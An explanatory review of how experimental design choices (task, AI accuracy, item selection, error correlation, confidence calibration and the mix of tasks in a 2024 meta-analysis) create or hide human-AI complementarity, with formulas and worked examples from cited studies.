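# How task selection and manipulated AI accuracy create or hide human-AI complementarity in experiments

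## What a complementarity experiment measures

Human-AI complementarity occurs when a person and an AI system get more decisions right together than either would alone. Researchers look for it mostly with tasks that have a known correct answer, such as judging whether a knee scan shows a lesion or whether a hotel review is fake. Each scan or review is an item. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled the results of 106 such experiments in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* In more than 95% of the human-AI systems studied, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output.

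The standard experiment compares the percentage of correct answers on the same set of items under three conditions: people judging alone, the AI judging alone, and people judging with the AI's advice (the team).

Measuring the AI's accuracy alone requires no participants, only running the model on the study's items, yet researchers have sometimes neglected it. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) reviewed earlier studies of AI explanations and found a quiz experiment whose report said that the AI beats top trivia players but did not give its exact accuracy on the study's own questions. Without that figure, readers can't tell whether the people in the team added anything.

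The human arm and the team arm can use different people, or the same people twice. When the same people serve in both, they typically commit to an answer, see the AI's, then give a final one. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, reanalysed seven medical studies of this kind. This design has the large advantage of recording what the advice changed in every judgement. But it may also make people stick to their first answer, in which case the order of the steps affects the result.

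### Beating the human, or beating both

A team can clear two different bars. Augmentation means that the team does better than the human alone, whether or not it beats the AI. Complementarity asks for more:

team accuracy > the higher of human accuracy and AI accuracy

Vaccaro and many others call this second outcome "synergy".

One of the seven medical studies shows the difference between augmentation and complementarity. Twelve radiologists classified knee MRI scans with advice from a simulated AI, meaning that the experimenters arranged the advice themselves. The radiologists alone were right 76% of the time, the AI alone 80%, and the radiologists with the advice 77%. The team achieved augmentation by one point but not complementarity, because it scored three points below the AI. In another of the seven studies, 21 endoscopists diagnosed video clips of colorectal lesions with a real AI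 tool. The endoscopists scored 77% alone and the tool scored 73%. Together they scored 80%, which is complementarity because the team beat both.

Which baseline matters depends on whether the AI could be allowed to decide alone. Where law, ethics or safety rules that out, Vaccaro and colleagues accept augmentation as a useful measure. Where nothing rules it out and only accuracy matters, the knee result supports leaving the radiologist out. A reported improvement over people alone can hide the fact that the AI alone did better than the team. In one fake-review study that Bansal and colleagues list, people alone were right 51.1% of the time, the team 74.6% and the AI alone 87.0%.

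### The four cells

Three percentages show whether a team succeeded, but explaining why requires knowing which items each member got right. There are only four possibilities for each item. The example below returns to the radiologists and their simulated AI, with Campagner and colleagues' counts scaled down to 100 items and rounded to preserve the two accuracies.

| | AI right | AI wrong | Total |
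|---|---|---|---|
| Human right | 62 | 14 | 76 |
| Human wrong | 18 | 6 | 24 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

The totals at the edges of the table give standalone accuracy, which is 76 for the radiologist and 80 for the AI. Only the radiologist was correct on 14 items, and on these the radiologist could improve on the AI. Only the AI was correct on another 18. Someone who chose the right answer whenever either member gave it would score 94. The room for gain is the 14-point difference between that score and the AI's.

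The radiologists captured very little of this. In the original counts, the AI was right and the radiologist initially wrong in 284 judgements, and the radiologists switched to the AI's answer in only 46 of them. They were much better at keeping their own correct answers, giving up only 21 out of 223. Campagner and colleagues describe this study and three others as a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI makes people less willing to correct it. That reading looks doubtful for the knee study, because these radiologists often overruled the AI, and were wrong more times than right when they did (238 against 202). They relied on the AI too little, where reliance is how far a person's final answers follow the AI's advice.

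Both got the remaining 6 items wrong, so a team that only chooses between its members' answers must fail on them. Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues (2024) point out in *Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration* that interaction could still correct some of these errors. For example, a radiologist who suspects a malignant tumour and an AI that reports no cancer might reach the correct diagnosis of a benign tumour by comparing their findings. The endoscopists did end up right in 245 of the 1,371 cases where both they and their tool were initially wrong.

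### Error correlation

Two teams with identical standalone accuracies can have very different prospects for complementarity, because those prospects also depend on how much the human and the AI fail on the same items. The usual measure of this overlap is the error correlation. Each item is scored 1 if the human got it wrong and 0 otherwise, the same is done for the AI, and the error correlation is the correlation between the two sets of scores. Zero means that an AI error is equally likely whether or not the human was wrong, and higher values mean that the two tend to fail together.

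Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, give the link to the four-cell table. Write $e_H$ and $e_A$ for the two error rates and $\rho$ for the error correlation. Then

$$P(\text{both wrong}) = e_H e_A + \rho\sqrt{e_H(1-e_H)\,e_A(1-e_A)}$$

With error rates of 24% and 20%, chance alone would put 4.8 items out of 100 in the both-wrong cell. The table has 6, so the correlation between the errors is close to zero (about 0.07). If the correlation were 0.4 and both accuracies stayed the same, the both-wrong cell would grow to 12. The AI alone would be right on 12 items. The human alone would be right on 8, down from 14, so the most the human could add to the AI would shrink by almost half.

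Error correlations around 0.3 or 0.4 are common between people and working models. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, compared human raters with two language models on 3,957 items that resemble the work of overseeing AI. They found an error correlation of 0.41 between humans and models, and 0.60 between the two models. *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026), a study of synthetic legal evidence, used 999 images and found correlations of 0.26 to 0.34 between people and any one model, and 0.66 to 0.84 among the models. Researchers who want to study a human-AI pair therefore can't substitute two people or two models.

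Some overlap between human and AI errors is to be expected, since a blurred image is hard for both. Hemmer and colleagues trace the errors that do not overlap to two sources. The human and the AI may have different information, as when a doctor has talked to the patient and the model has seen only the scan, or they may process the same information differently. Changing the overlap on purpose is difficult. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) reports twelve attempts to prompt language models into making forecasting errors that ran opposite to people's, one of which turned a positive correlation negative.

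Human and AI errors usually overlap moderately, but there are exceptions. In *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (2026), a pair of fine-tuned models and a majority of experts were both wrong on 20 of 89 management pitches, close to the roughly 19 expected if their errors were independent.

### An average over one combination

Every number so far is an average over a particular set of items, people and time, with a particular AI. Changing any of these changes how the cases are distributed across the four cells. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) includes this dependence in its definition, under which a team has complementarity only relative to a task and a dataset.

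The choice of items can greatly change the measured effect of AI assistance. Shi and colleagues gave some raters three candidate answers from a model, each with a short rationale. Across all 3,957 items, accuracy barely changed, from 62.5% without the candidates to 61.7% with them. But accuracy was over 30 points higher with the candidates on a set of questions about bias and fairness, and 26.3 points lower on a set of factual questions. An experiment using only one of these sets would have shown a large benefit or a large harm from this kind of assistance, depending on the set.

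Even "the human" needs a definition. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, collected several answers to each question and scored them two ways. Individual participants were right 43.5% of the time; the majority answer was right 49.9% of the time. Both are honest figures for human performance on the same questions, and a team has to clear a different bar depending on which one the experimenter reports. (In this case the AI, at 68.9%, beat both.)

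Changes over time are easier to overlook. A person may respond quite differently to advice on the first item than on the three-hundredth, after noticing a few of the AI's mistakes or finding it right so often that checking seems pointless. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) separates the immediate effect of assistance on someone who has never had it from the habituation effect, the further change that comes with repeated use. The two effects can have opposite signs, in which case a single average conceals both. Of the 274 randomised trials reviewed in the paper, only 51 dealt with the problem at all.

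A finding that complementarity is present or absent applies to the particular combination of task, people and AI system tested. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends treating any single study as "informative about a specific configuration". Vaccaro and colleagues give the same warning about their pooled results, because the tasks and people that researchers choose to study may not resemble those outside the laboratory.

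### Testing a mechanism or predicting performance in use

Whether this narrowness is a defect depends on the experiment's purpose. *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions* (Hullman, Kale and Hartline, 2024) lists several aims of such studies, including describing how well people perform in some situation and testing a hypothesis about how they decide. These aims lead to different design choices.

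Experiments that test a mechanism address causal questions, such as whether explanations or displays of the AI's confidence help people notice when the AI is wrong. An artificial set-up is often better for these questions because the experimenter can hold everything else constant. The psychologist Douglas Mook defended such set-ups more generally in his 1983 article "In defense of external invalidity". He argued that many laboratory studies are meant to test a theory's predictions about what will happen in the laboratory, or to show that something can happen even if it rarely does, rather than to predict the outside world.

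An experiment meant to predict performance in use has to estimate a quantity, such as how accurate a hospital's radiologists will be with a particular tool on the patients who actually come in. The more the study differs from the hospital, the less useful its estimate is. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) contrasts laboratory studies, where non-experts often stand in for the real decision-makers, with field experiments, which address the effect of a deployed system more directly.

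The same design choice can be sound for one purpose and misleading for the other. Bansal and colleagues tested whether explanations help a team achieve complementarity. They measured crowd workers' accuracy on their tasks and selected items on which the AI was about as accurate, so that each side would have errors to correct. The teams outperformed both the workers alone and the AI alone on every task, but explanations brought no significant improvement over showing the AI's confidence score. This is a strong result about explanations, because they did not help even under favourable conditions. It is nearly useless for predicting how often such teams would beat their AI on reviews that were not selected this way. Bansal and colleagues did not present it as such a forecast, though a reader who remembers only "complementarity on every task" could easily take it for one.

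Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) note in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* that most studies combine similar design choices, so their data come from a small part of the range of possible experiments. Participants typically complete one session, with a median of 30 items, and receive no practice and no feedback on which answers were correct.

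Six of these choices do much of the work, and a designer meets them in roughly the following order:

1. the task, which largely settles how good people and machines are to begin with;
2. the AI's accuracy, which the designer can take as it comes, match to the human's, or set by hand;
3. the items, drawn as they occur in practice or picked for some property;
4. the participants, and what to tell them about the AI;
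5. the feedback, that is, whether participants learn the correct answer after each item;
6. the length of the study, from a few minutes to months of ordinary work.

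## How the accuracy gap limits what a team can gain

The choice of task and AI determines how accurate the human and the AI are when each works alone. The difference between these two accuracies is the accuracy gap, so the limit it places on the team's gain is set before the experiment begins.

### Room for gain

Let $B$ be the share of items that both members get right, $W$ the share that only the human gets right, and $R$ the share that only the AI gets right. Human accuracy is then $h = B + W$ and AI accuracy is $a = B + R$. Perfect choice between their answers would add $W$ to the AI's score or $R$ to the human's. The better member always has the smaller amount to gain, so

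$$\text{room for gain} = \min(W, R)$$

The accuracy gap between the AI and the human is $a - h = R - W$, where $R$ is the share of cases that only the AI gets right and $W$ is the share that only the human gets right. The AI's lead can grow only if $R$ grows or $W$ shrinks, and $W$ is the most that the human can add to the accuracy of a better AI.

Putting a number on $W$ requires an assumption about how the errors overlap. The simplest is independence. The AI errs on a share $1-a$ of the items and the human gets a share $h$ of those right, so $W = h(1-a)$. If the errors have a correlation $\rho$, the formula for the both-wrong cell gives

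$$W = h(1-a) - \rho\sqrt{h(1-h)\,a(1-a)}$$

For a human who is right on 70% of the items:

| AI accuracy | Accuracy gap | Room for gain, independent errors | Room for gain, error correlation 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.168 |
| 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.103 |
| 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.07 | 0.043 |
| 0.98 | 0.28 | 0.014 | 0.001 |

The human is equally accurate in every row, but the most they could add falls from 21 points to 1.4. A correlation of 0.2 is weaker than those researchers have measured between people and working models, yet it removes nearly all of the possible gain in the last row. Experimenters who write the AI's errors by hand also set this correlation, even if unintentionally. Bansal and colleagues point out that with a much stronger AI, the human may make every error the AI makes. $W$ is then zero, and a human overseer can't catch any of the AI's mistakes.

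Teams can have less to gain in real data than the independence column shows. Xu and colleagues measured accuracies of 68.9% for the AI and 49.9% for the majority answer among people. If the errors had been independent, the people alone would have been right on 15.5% of items. The actual figure was 8.9%, and a rule that used both sides' confidence to choose between the answers gained just 0.4 points over the AI. The gain was larger on 122 items chosen because the AI's confidence was low. On those items, the AI scored 37.7% and the people 35.2%. Choosing the correct answer whenever either side had it would have added 15.6 points, and the best rule added 4.1.

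Small gains are also hard to detect. Xu and colleagues aimed for at least 1,500 items because an earlier study had found that a human-AI combination beat its AI by only 1.6 points. They observed a gain of 0.4 points and estimated that they had about a 5% chance of a statistically significant result for a gain that small. A null result from an experiment with a wide accuracy gap is therefore weak evidence that the human added nothing.

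The member of a team that is less accurate on average may still be more accurate on some types of item. In the same data, people trailed the AI by 19 points overall but were slightly more accurate (83.3% to 81.7%) on Hidden Agenda, a set of items that tests the detection of deception. *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) summarises a 2022 proof by Donahue and colleagues, who described each member by its error rate on each type of case. In that framework, complementarity is impossible if both members' error rates are constant across types, or if one member is at least as good on every type. So a wide average gap does not rule out complementarity if the weaker member is better on some types and the team can tell which types those are.

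### Break-even accuracy

Perfect choice is a generous assumption. People miss some of the AI's errors and overturn some of its correct answers. Let $C$ be the share of the AI's correct answers on which the team also ends up right, and $D$ the share of the AI's errors on which the team ends up right. Team accuracy is

$$T = aC + (1-a)D$$

The team beats the AI when the errors it rescues, $(1-a)D$, outnumber the correct answers it spoils, $a(1-C)$. Solving for $a$ gives

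$$a < \frac{D}{D + 1 - C}$$

The right-hand side is the break-even accuracy, above which a team that behaves this way does worse than its AI.

Suppose a team is right on 95% of the cases the AI gets right ($C = 0.95$) and 57% of the cases the AI gets wrong ($D = 0.57$). The team matches the AI when the AI's accuracy is $0.57/0.62 = 0.919$. With an AI that is right 84% of the time, the team scores 0.889 and beats it by almost five points. With an AI that is right 95% of the time, the team scores 0.931 and loses by almost two points, even though the people behave identically in both cases. The team loses because the more accurate AI gives 19 correct answers for every error, so for each AI error, the team corrects 0.57 answers on average and spoils 0.95. An experimenter could therefore find complementarity or fail to find it with the same human behaviour, depending on which AI they picked.

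For the radiologists in the knee study, the counts imply a $C$ of about 0.81 and a $D$ of about 0.63. The same formula then puts break-even at 0.77, just below the simulated AI's accuracy of 0.80. To beat a very accurate AI, a team must overturn far fewer of the AI's correct answers. If the AI is 98% accurate and the team corrects half of the AI's errors, it can overturn only about one in a hundred of the AI's correct answers.

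Complementarity also requires the team to beat the human working alone, which sets a lower limit on the AI's accuracy, $a > (h-D)/(C-D)$. If the people in the worked example score 0.80 alone, they achieve complementarity with any AI whose accuracy is between about 0.61 and 0.92.

The analysis so far assumes that $C$ and $D$ stay fixed as the AI's accuracy changes. One good reason to doubt this is that people have an incentive to defer more to a better AI. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) models someone who can either accept the AI's answer or make the effort to work the problem out. A rational person accepts whenever the AI's chance of being right exceeds their own chance minus an allowance for the effort. As the AI improves, they accept more often, which raises $C$ and lowers $D$. In the extreme case, they always accept, and the team is exactly as accurate as the AI.

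Short of that extreme, deference can raise or lower the break-even accuracy, which depends on the ratio of $D$ to $1-C$. Suppose again that the AI is 95% accurate, and that its accuracy makes people more deferential, so that $C$ rises to 0.98. The team scores 0.951 if $D$ falls to 0.40, just above the AI, but 0.946 if $D$ falls to 0.30, just below it. Finding out which happens requires an experiment with the more accurate AI.

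$D$ can also fall without any change in people's attitude. If a new model fixes the mistakes that people found easy to spot, the remaining ones are harder to catch.

How the AI's output is presented affects both $C$ and $D$. In experiments by Bansal and colleagues, explanations often raised accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong, with little net change. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, got better results with a fact-checking assistant on items where the model had low confidence. Showing raters only the evidence the assistant had found, without its verdict, raised their accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% where the model's judgment was correct. Where it was incorrect, their accuracy did not clearly change (61.5% to 64.0%). With those percentages as $C$ and $D$, break-even rises from 0.68 to 0.76.

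$C$ and $D$ are also averages over people. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023) divided participants into those who over-relied on the AI and those who did not. Only the second group achieved complementarity, and it did so with and without time pressure, so one break-even figure for the whole sample would describe neither group.

A reader also cannot recover $C$ and $D$ from how often people followed the AI. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives the example of an AI that is right on two thirds of items and people who follow it on two thirds of items. They score 100% if they override the AI exactly when it is wrong, but 33.3% if they override it only when it is right. Readers can work out a study's break-even point only if the study reports team accuracy separately for the AI's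 correct and incorrect answers.

### The noisy-image experiment

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022) ran the best-known empirical test of how the gap matters, in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*. They distorted 1,200 photographs from 16 categories, such as bear, oven and bicycle, at four levels of noise each, which made 4,800 images. Each of 145 participants classified 200 images and rated their confidence in each answer as low, medium or high. This produced 28,997 classifications, at least six for every image.

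Five well-known image-recognition networks classified the same images. The researchers tuned each network to the noise at four levels, from no extra training to ten passes through the noisy images. They varied the noise and the tuning to produce a wide range of accuracies. Noise made the task harder for both people and networks, while tuning changed the networks' accuracy relative to people's, and at high noise some tuned networks became more accurate than people. The range of accuracy gaps in the data therefore results from the design and shouldn't be taken as the range in any real application.

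The participants worked alone, and a statistical model combined their answers with the networks' afterwards. The model assumes that the human and the network each have a hidden score for each of the 16 categories, and that their scores may be correlated. It learns from images with known answers how strongly each one's scores favour the true category, how correlated the scores are, and how much weight to give a rating of "high" confidence. It then estimates the most probable category for new images.

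Steyvers and colleagues compared each human-network pair with a pair of humans and a pair of different networks. Four noise levels, four degrees of tuning and 20 pairings of networks gave 320 comparisons. The mixed pairs beat both alternatives only within a "relatively narrow band" where the human and the network had similar accuracies. Pairs that included AlexNet, a weak network, sometimes did worse than two humans. Inside the band, the mixed pairs won because their members' hidden scores were less correlated. The correlation was about 0.4 between humans and networks, compared with about 0.7 between two humans and 0.65 to 0.75 between two networks.

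The paper also derives the band mathematically. Write $s_H$ and $s_M$ for how far each member's score for the true category stands out from the noise, and assume that the noise is equal for both. A pair's accuracy rises with a strength $r$, which for two networks and for a mixed pair is

$$r_{MM} = s_M\sqrt{\frac{2}{1+\rho_{MM}}} \qquad r_{HM} = \sqrt{\frac{s_H^2 + s_M^2 - 2\rho_{HM}\,s_H s_M}{1-\rho_{HM}^2}}$$

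with the two-human case analogous to the first. The mixed pair wins when its strength is the largest of the three. These formulas give a sense of how wide the band is. With correlations close to the measured ones (0.33 for the mixed pair and 0.71 for two networks), a human needs to be right on roughly 70% of images to be a better partner for a 90% network than a second network would be. If the human's scores were completely uncorrelated with the network's, roughly 35% would be enough. Low correlation widens the band a great deal, but some limit remains.

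It would be easy to misread this as a limit on complementarity in the sense of beating the better single member. Two networks usually do better than one, so beating a pair of them is a higher bar. By the same formulas,

$$r_{HM}^2 - s_M^2 = \frac{(s_H - \rho_{HM}\,s_M)^2}{1-\rho_{HM}^2}$$

which is never negative. An ideal combination is thus at least as accurate as the better member whatever the gap, though the gain can be tiny. The band really answers a staffing question, namely whether to add a person, another person or another model. It does not forecast what happens when people read an AI's advice and make up their own minds, since they have no statistical model to tell them how much weight each answer deserves.

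### What reliable confidence adds

A team of two can't gain anything from knowing only which member is better on average. If their votes are weighted by accuracy, the more accurate member wins every disagreement, so the team's answers are exactly that member's. Kerrigan, Smyth and Steyvers (2021), in *Combining Human Predictions with Model Probabilities via Confusion Matrices and Calibration*, made this point and showed that a team can gain by using confidence on individual items. On noisy photographs, people had an error rate of 10.0% and a network 11.1%. Combining the people's answers with the network's calibrated confidence cut the error rate to 6.6%. (Confidence is calibrated if, for example, 80% of the answers given with 80% confidence are right.) They then changed the network's confidence without changing its answers. Overconfidence moved the combined error rate towards the network's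 own, and underconfidence moved it towards the human's, so a team's gain depends on the AI's calibration as well as its accuracy.

However, calibration alone does not guarantee that a team will be more accurate than its members. Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024), in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, considered fixed rules that turn two members' calibrated confidences into a yes-or-no answer. They proved that any such rule will in some situations score below the *less* accurate member, unless it almost always follows the same member. The only exception is that a rule can safely defer to a member who is completely certain.

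An AI's confidence can be right on average but wrong on the items where the team members disagree. Imagine 100 items on which an AI is 90% confident and makes 10 errors. If the human disagrees with it on 12 items that include 9 of those errors, the AI is right on only 3 of the 12. If the human instead disagrees on 12 items that the AI got right, the AI is right on all 12. Its stated confidence is 90% in both cases. Peng and colleagues say that either independent errors or knowledge of how the two members' errors are related can help. Kerrigan and colleagues assumed that the errors were independent and estimated the rest from labelled examples, sometimes as few as ten.

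People who start using a new AI often lack even ten. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* asks when a forecaster who is unsure of the AI's quality can be certain of benefiting from it, compared with forecasting alone. If the errors of the two are positively correlated, the condition is

$$\gamma < \delta v$$

where $\gamma$ is the largest covariance between their errors that the forecaster thinks possible, $\delta$ is the smallest plausible covariance between the AI's forecast and the truth, and $v$ is the share of the variance in the forecaster's own estimates that is error. The more the errors overlap, the better the AI or the worse the human has to be. In a simulation with an error correlation of 0.8, the cautious rule built on this condition beat the human alone only when the human was noisier than the AI. With real forecasts from people and GPT-5, the correlation was 0.96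 on questions about future events, and combining them did nothing for accuracy. It was 0.22 on the results of survey experiments, and there the combination cut the squared error by about 3%.

How much confidence can help a team also depends on the accuracy gap. *The Importance of Metacognitive Sensitivity in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Li and Steyvers, 2025) defines a member's sensitivity as the chance that a randomly chosen right answer carries more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. At 0.5, confidence is useless for telling right answers from wrong ones, and at 1 it separates them perfectly. The paper also gives a formula for the accuracy of a team that always follows whichever member is more likely to be right. The table applies this formula to a human who is right on 70% of items and equally sure about all of them, assuming the human's and the AI's errors are independent.

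| AI accuracy | Room for gain | Gain if the AI's sensitivity is 0.80 | Gain if it is 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.21 | 0.094 | 0.159 |
| 0.80 | 0.14 | 0.043 | 0.096 |
| 0.90 | 0.07 | 0.009 | 0.039 |
| 0.98 | 0.014 | 0.0001 | 0.004 |

A wide accuracy gap reduces both the room for improvement and the fraction of it that the team can capture. At a confidence sensitivity of 0.80, the team captures nearly half of the room when the human and the AI are equally accurate, but only about an eighth when the AI's accuracy is 0.90. Even when a strong AI is unsure, its answer is usually more likely to be right than the human's, so switching to the human's answer seldom helps. More sensitive confidence raises the limit, and it quadruples the gain at an AI accuracy of 0.90.

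Li and Steyvers checked the theory on 4,000 pairings of people and networks from the noisy-image data. Predicted and actual team accuracy correlated at 0.92. Sometimes a less accurate person with more sensitive confidence was a better partner for a network than a more accurate person. Two people working together face similar limits. Li and Steyvers cite a 2010 experiment by Bahrami and colleagues in which pairs judged visual contrast and discussed their disagreements. The pairs did better than their better member only when the two had similar accuracies.

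A language model's confidence isn't always good enough to help decide when to turn to a person. On the deception items in the study by Xu and colleagues, the model's confidence had a sensitivity of about 0.5, which made it useless for this decision. Across all the items, the rules for choosing between the human and AI answers kept the AI's answer 93% to 99% of the time.

In *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making*, Yáñez, Luo and colleagues (2024) got a more encouraging result with a harder task. They used judgments from 171 neuroscience experts who had seen two versions of a study's abstract, one with altered results, and picked the one they thought was real. Three Llama 2 language models were more accurate than the experts on the same task, but adding an expert's judgment, weighted by confidence, still improved every combination of the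 models. Without the confidence ratings, teams with an expert no longer reliably beat teams of models alone. On the noisy images, by contrast, discarding confidence made no difference to the human-network teams.

Yáñez and colleagues limited the accuracy gap between people and models. They did not use the models that scored highest on this task, and they chose abstracts altered by GPT-4 over ones altered by human experts because the models' lead was smaller on the GPT-4 abstracts. They say they made both choices because a vastly superior partner could prevent complementarity.

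## Choosing the kind of task

The broadest evidence on how the choice of task affects complementarity is a meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues (Nature Human Behaviour, October 2024), which combines the results of many experiments into one average. People mostly cite it for that average, which is negative, but the differences between tasks are more useful to someone designing an experiment.

### The pooled result

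Vaccaro and colleagues searched three databases for experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. To qualify, a paper had to report the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. Of the 5,126 papers they found, 74 qualified. These described 106 experiments and gave 370 comparisons (effect sizes), because many experiments had several conditions or measures.

The experiments measured performance in different units, so the meta-analysis converts each comparison to Hedges' $g$:

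$$g = J\,\frac{\bar{x}_{\text{team}} - \bar{x}_{\text{baseline}}}{s}, \qquad J \approx 1 - \frac{3}{4(n_1+n_2)-9}$$

The numerator is the difference between the two groups' average scores, and $s$ is the standard deviation of scores within the groups. The factor $J$ is slightly below 1 and corrects for overestimated effects in small samples, where $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers of people in each group. If a team averages 77% against a baseline of 80%, and $s$ is 10 points, $g$ is about -0.3. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

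Because $g$ is measured in standard deviations, it also depends on how noisy the test is. If someone's true accuracy is 80%, their score will vary by about 10 points by chance on a 15-item test, but by less than 2 points on a 500-item test. The same three-point shortfall therefore produces a larger $g$ on the longer test. Vaccaro and colleagues note that the experiments in their sample used from 15 to 500 distinct images, and that their model does not adjust for this.

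The table gives the averages for all the effects and for the two divisions that matter most here.

| Effects included | Number | Team against its better member | Team against the human alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 370 | -0.23 | +0.64 |
| Human better alone | 121 | +0.46 | +0.40 |
| AI better alone | 249 | -0.54 | +0.74 |
| Decision tasks | 336 | -0.27 | +0.65 |
| Creation tasks | 34 | +0.19 | +0.52 |

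On average, these teams achieved augmentation but not complementarity. The 95% confidence intervals are -0.39 to -0.07 for the first overall figure and 0.53 to 0.74 for the second. Both results held up when Vaccaro and colleagues removed outliers and when they left out one experiment at a time.

The effects vary widely around these averages. The usual measure is $I^2$, the percentage of the variation between effects that sampling error does not explain. It was 97.7% for complementarity and 93.8% for augmentation. A high $I^2$ shows that the true effects differ, but not by how much. The supplementary tables give a between-effects variance of 1.19 for complementarity, or a standard deviation of about 1.1, nearly five times the size of the average. If the true effects followed a bell curve, about four in ten would be above zero. Similarly, 140 of the 315 effects from decision tasks scored on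 accuracy were positive.

Most of this variation was between experiments rather than between conditions within them. Changing the interface within a study usually affected the result less than differences in set-up between studies did.

### How the mix of tasks sets the average

The division by which member was better alone is the sharpest in the meta-analysis. If a share $p$ of the effects comes from tasks where the AI is better, a rough overall average is

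$$0.46(1-p) - 0.54p = 0.46 - p$$

This is zero at $p = 0.46$ and reaches the published -0.23 at $p = 0.69$. The actual share was 249 out of 370, or 0.67, which gives -0.21. The small discrepancy is unsurprising, because the calculation, unlike the real model, doesn't give more weight to precise effects or allow for several effects coming from one experiment.

The same calculation for augmentation gives $0.40 + 0.34p$, which moves in the opposite direction.

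| Share of effects where the AI is better | Rough average against the better member | Rough average against the human |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | +0.26 | +0.47 |
| 0.46 | 0.00 | +0.56 |
| 0.67 (the actual share) | -0.21 | +0.63 |
| 0.90 | -0.44 | +0.71 |

If researchers chose more tasks at which AI excels, they would find more augmentation and less complementarity, even if nobody's skill at using AI changed. The pooled figure of -0.23 therefore describes the tasks that researchers picked between 2020 and 2023. A hospital or law firm that wants to use the meta-analysis should first find out whether humans or the AI perform better alone on its own work, then look at the matching row. Even that row is only a starting point, because effects also vary widely within each row.

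The room for gain depends on the size of the accuracy gap and not on which member leads, so it can't explain why it matters who is ahead. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. They point to experiments by Cabrera and colleagues, in which an AI with a fixed accuracy of 73% led to complementarity on bird photographs, where people were strong, but not on fake hotel reviews, where they were weak.

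The pattern could also arise without any difference in judgement. The human nearly always had the final say, so a person who ignored the AI would score the same as they would alone. When the human is more accurate than the AI, that score is the baseline for complementarity, so any net benefit from the advice counts as a gain. When the AI is more accurate, the advice has to raise the person's score above the AI's before the team shows any gain.

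Suppose people adopt the AI's answer on 40% of the items that only the AI gets right, and abandon their own answer on 10% of the items that only they get right. Suppose also that people's errors are independent of the AI's, and that the final answer is wrong whenever both are wrong.

| | Human 80%, AI 70% | Human 70%, AI 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Only the AI right | 14% | 24% |
| Only the human right | 24% | 14% |
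| Team accuracy | 83.2% | 78.2% |
| Against the better member | +3.2 points | -1.8 points |
| Against the human alone | +3.2 points | +8.2 points |

People behave identically in both columns, but only the first team achieves complementarity. The second team shows more augmentation, as in the meta-analysis. An experimenter who finds complementarity on a task where people outperform the AI therefore can't conclude that those people are unusually good at using advice.

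### Decision tasks and creation tasks

Vaccaro and colleagues also divided the experiments by what participants had to produce. In a decision task, participants choose from a fixed set of options or give a number. In a creation task, they produce something open-ended, such as a summary or a picture. On average, teams did worse than their better member alone on decision tasks and better on creation tasks. The difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant ($p = 0.006$), but the average gain on creation tasks was not clearly above zero. That average is based on only 34 effects, and its confidence interval runs from -0.09 to 0.48.

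Their explanation is that creation tasks combine work that needs human insight with routine work that an AI can do well. For example, an illustrator decides what a picture should show and the AI fills in the details. In most decision tasks, the human and the AI each make the whole decision, so one answer is redundant whenever they agree.

Creation tasks may have had an advantage partly because the AI was often weaker than the human at them. According to the supplementary tables, teams on creation tasks beat the AI alone by 1.07 and the human alone by 0.52. On decision tasks, they beat the AI alone by 0.22 and the human alone by 0.65. Vaccaro and colleagues analysed each factor in a separate regression, which can't separate the effect of task type from that of the AI's relative strength. Text and image generators have improved a lot since 2023, so if creation tasks did well only because the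 AI was weak, repeating them with a current model could give a negative result.

Even when people outperform the AI on a creation task, combining the two may not produce complementarity. In an experiment by Lai and colleagues (2022), which the meta-analysis includes, people edited AI-drafted summaries. Summaries that people wrote alone scored 5.8 out of 7, compared with 5.5 for the edited summaries and 4.7 for the AI's. Starting from a weaker draft seems to have lowered the quality of people's summaries.

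When a task can be split into parts, researchers can assign each part to the human or the AI, whichever does it better. Only three of the 106 experiments set such a division in advance. In one, by Lee and colleagues (2021), physical therapists reviewed an analysis of each patient and gave the AI feedback on particular features, and the AI then made the assessment. It was right 93% of the time, compared with 75% for the therapists and 87% for the AI without their feedback. The average effect across the three experiments was positive (0.22), but they produced only four effects, far too few to settle whether dividing tasks this way helps.

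The kind of data in a task also made a difference. Teams roughly matched their better member on tasks with images (0.07) but did much worse than that member on purely numerical tasks (-1.08, from 24 effects), where they also fell far below the AI alone. We would expect this if people often overrule calculations they can't improve on.

### How researchers' choices shape the evidence

Vaccaro and colleagues use the term "research topic selection bias" for the risk that researchers study atypical tasks and people. This differs from publication bias, which arises when journals print some results more readily than others. Even if every experiment were published, the pooled average would still depend on which experiments researchers chose to run.

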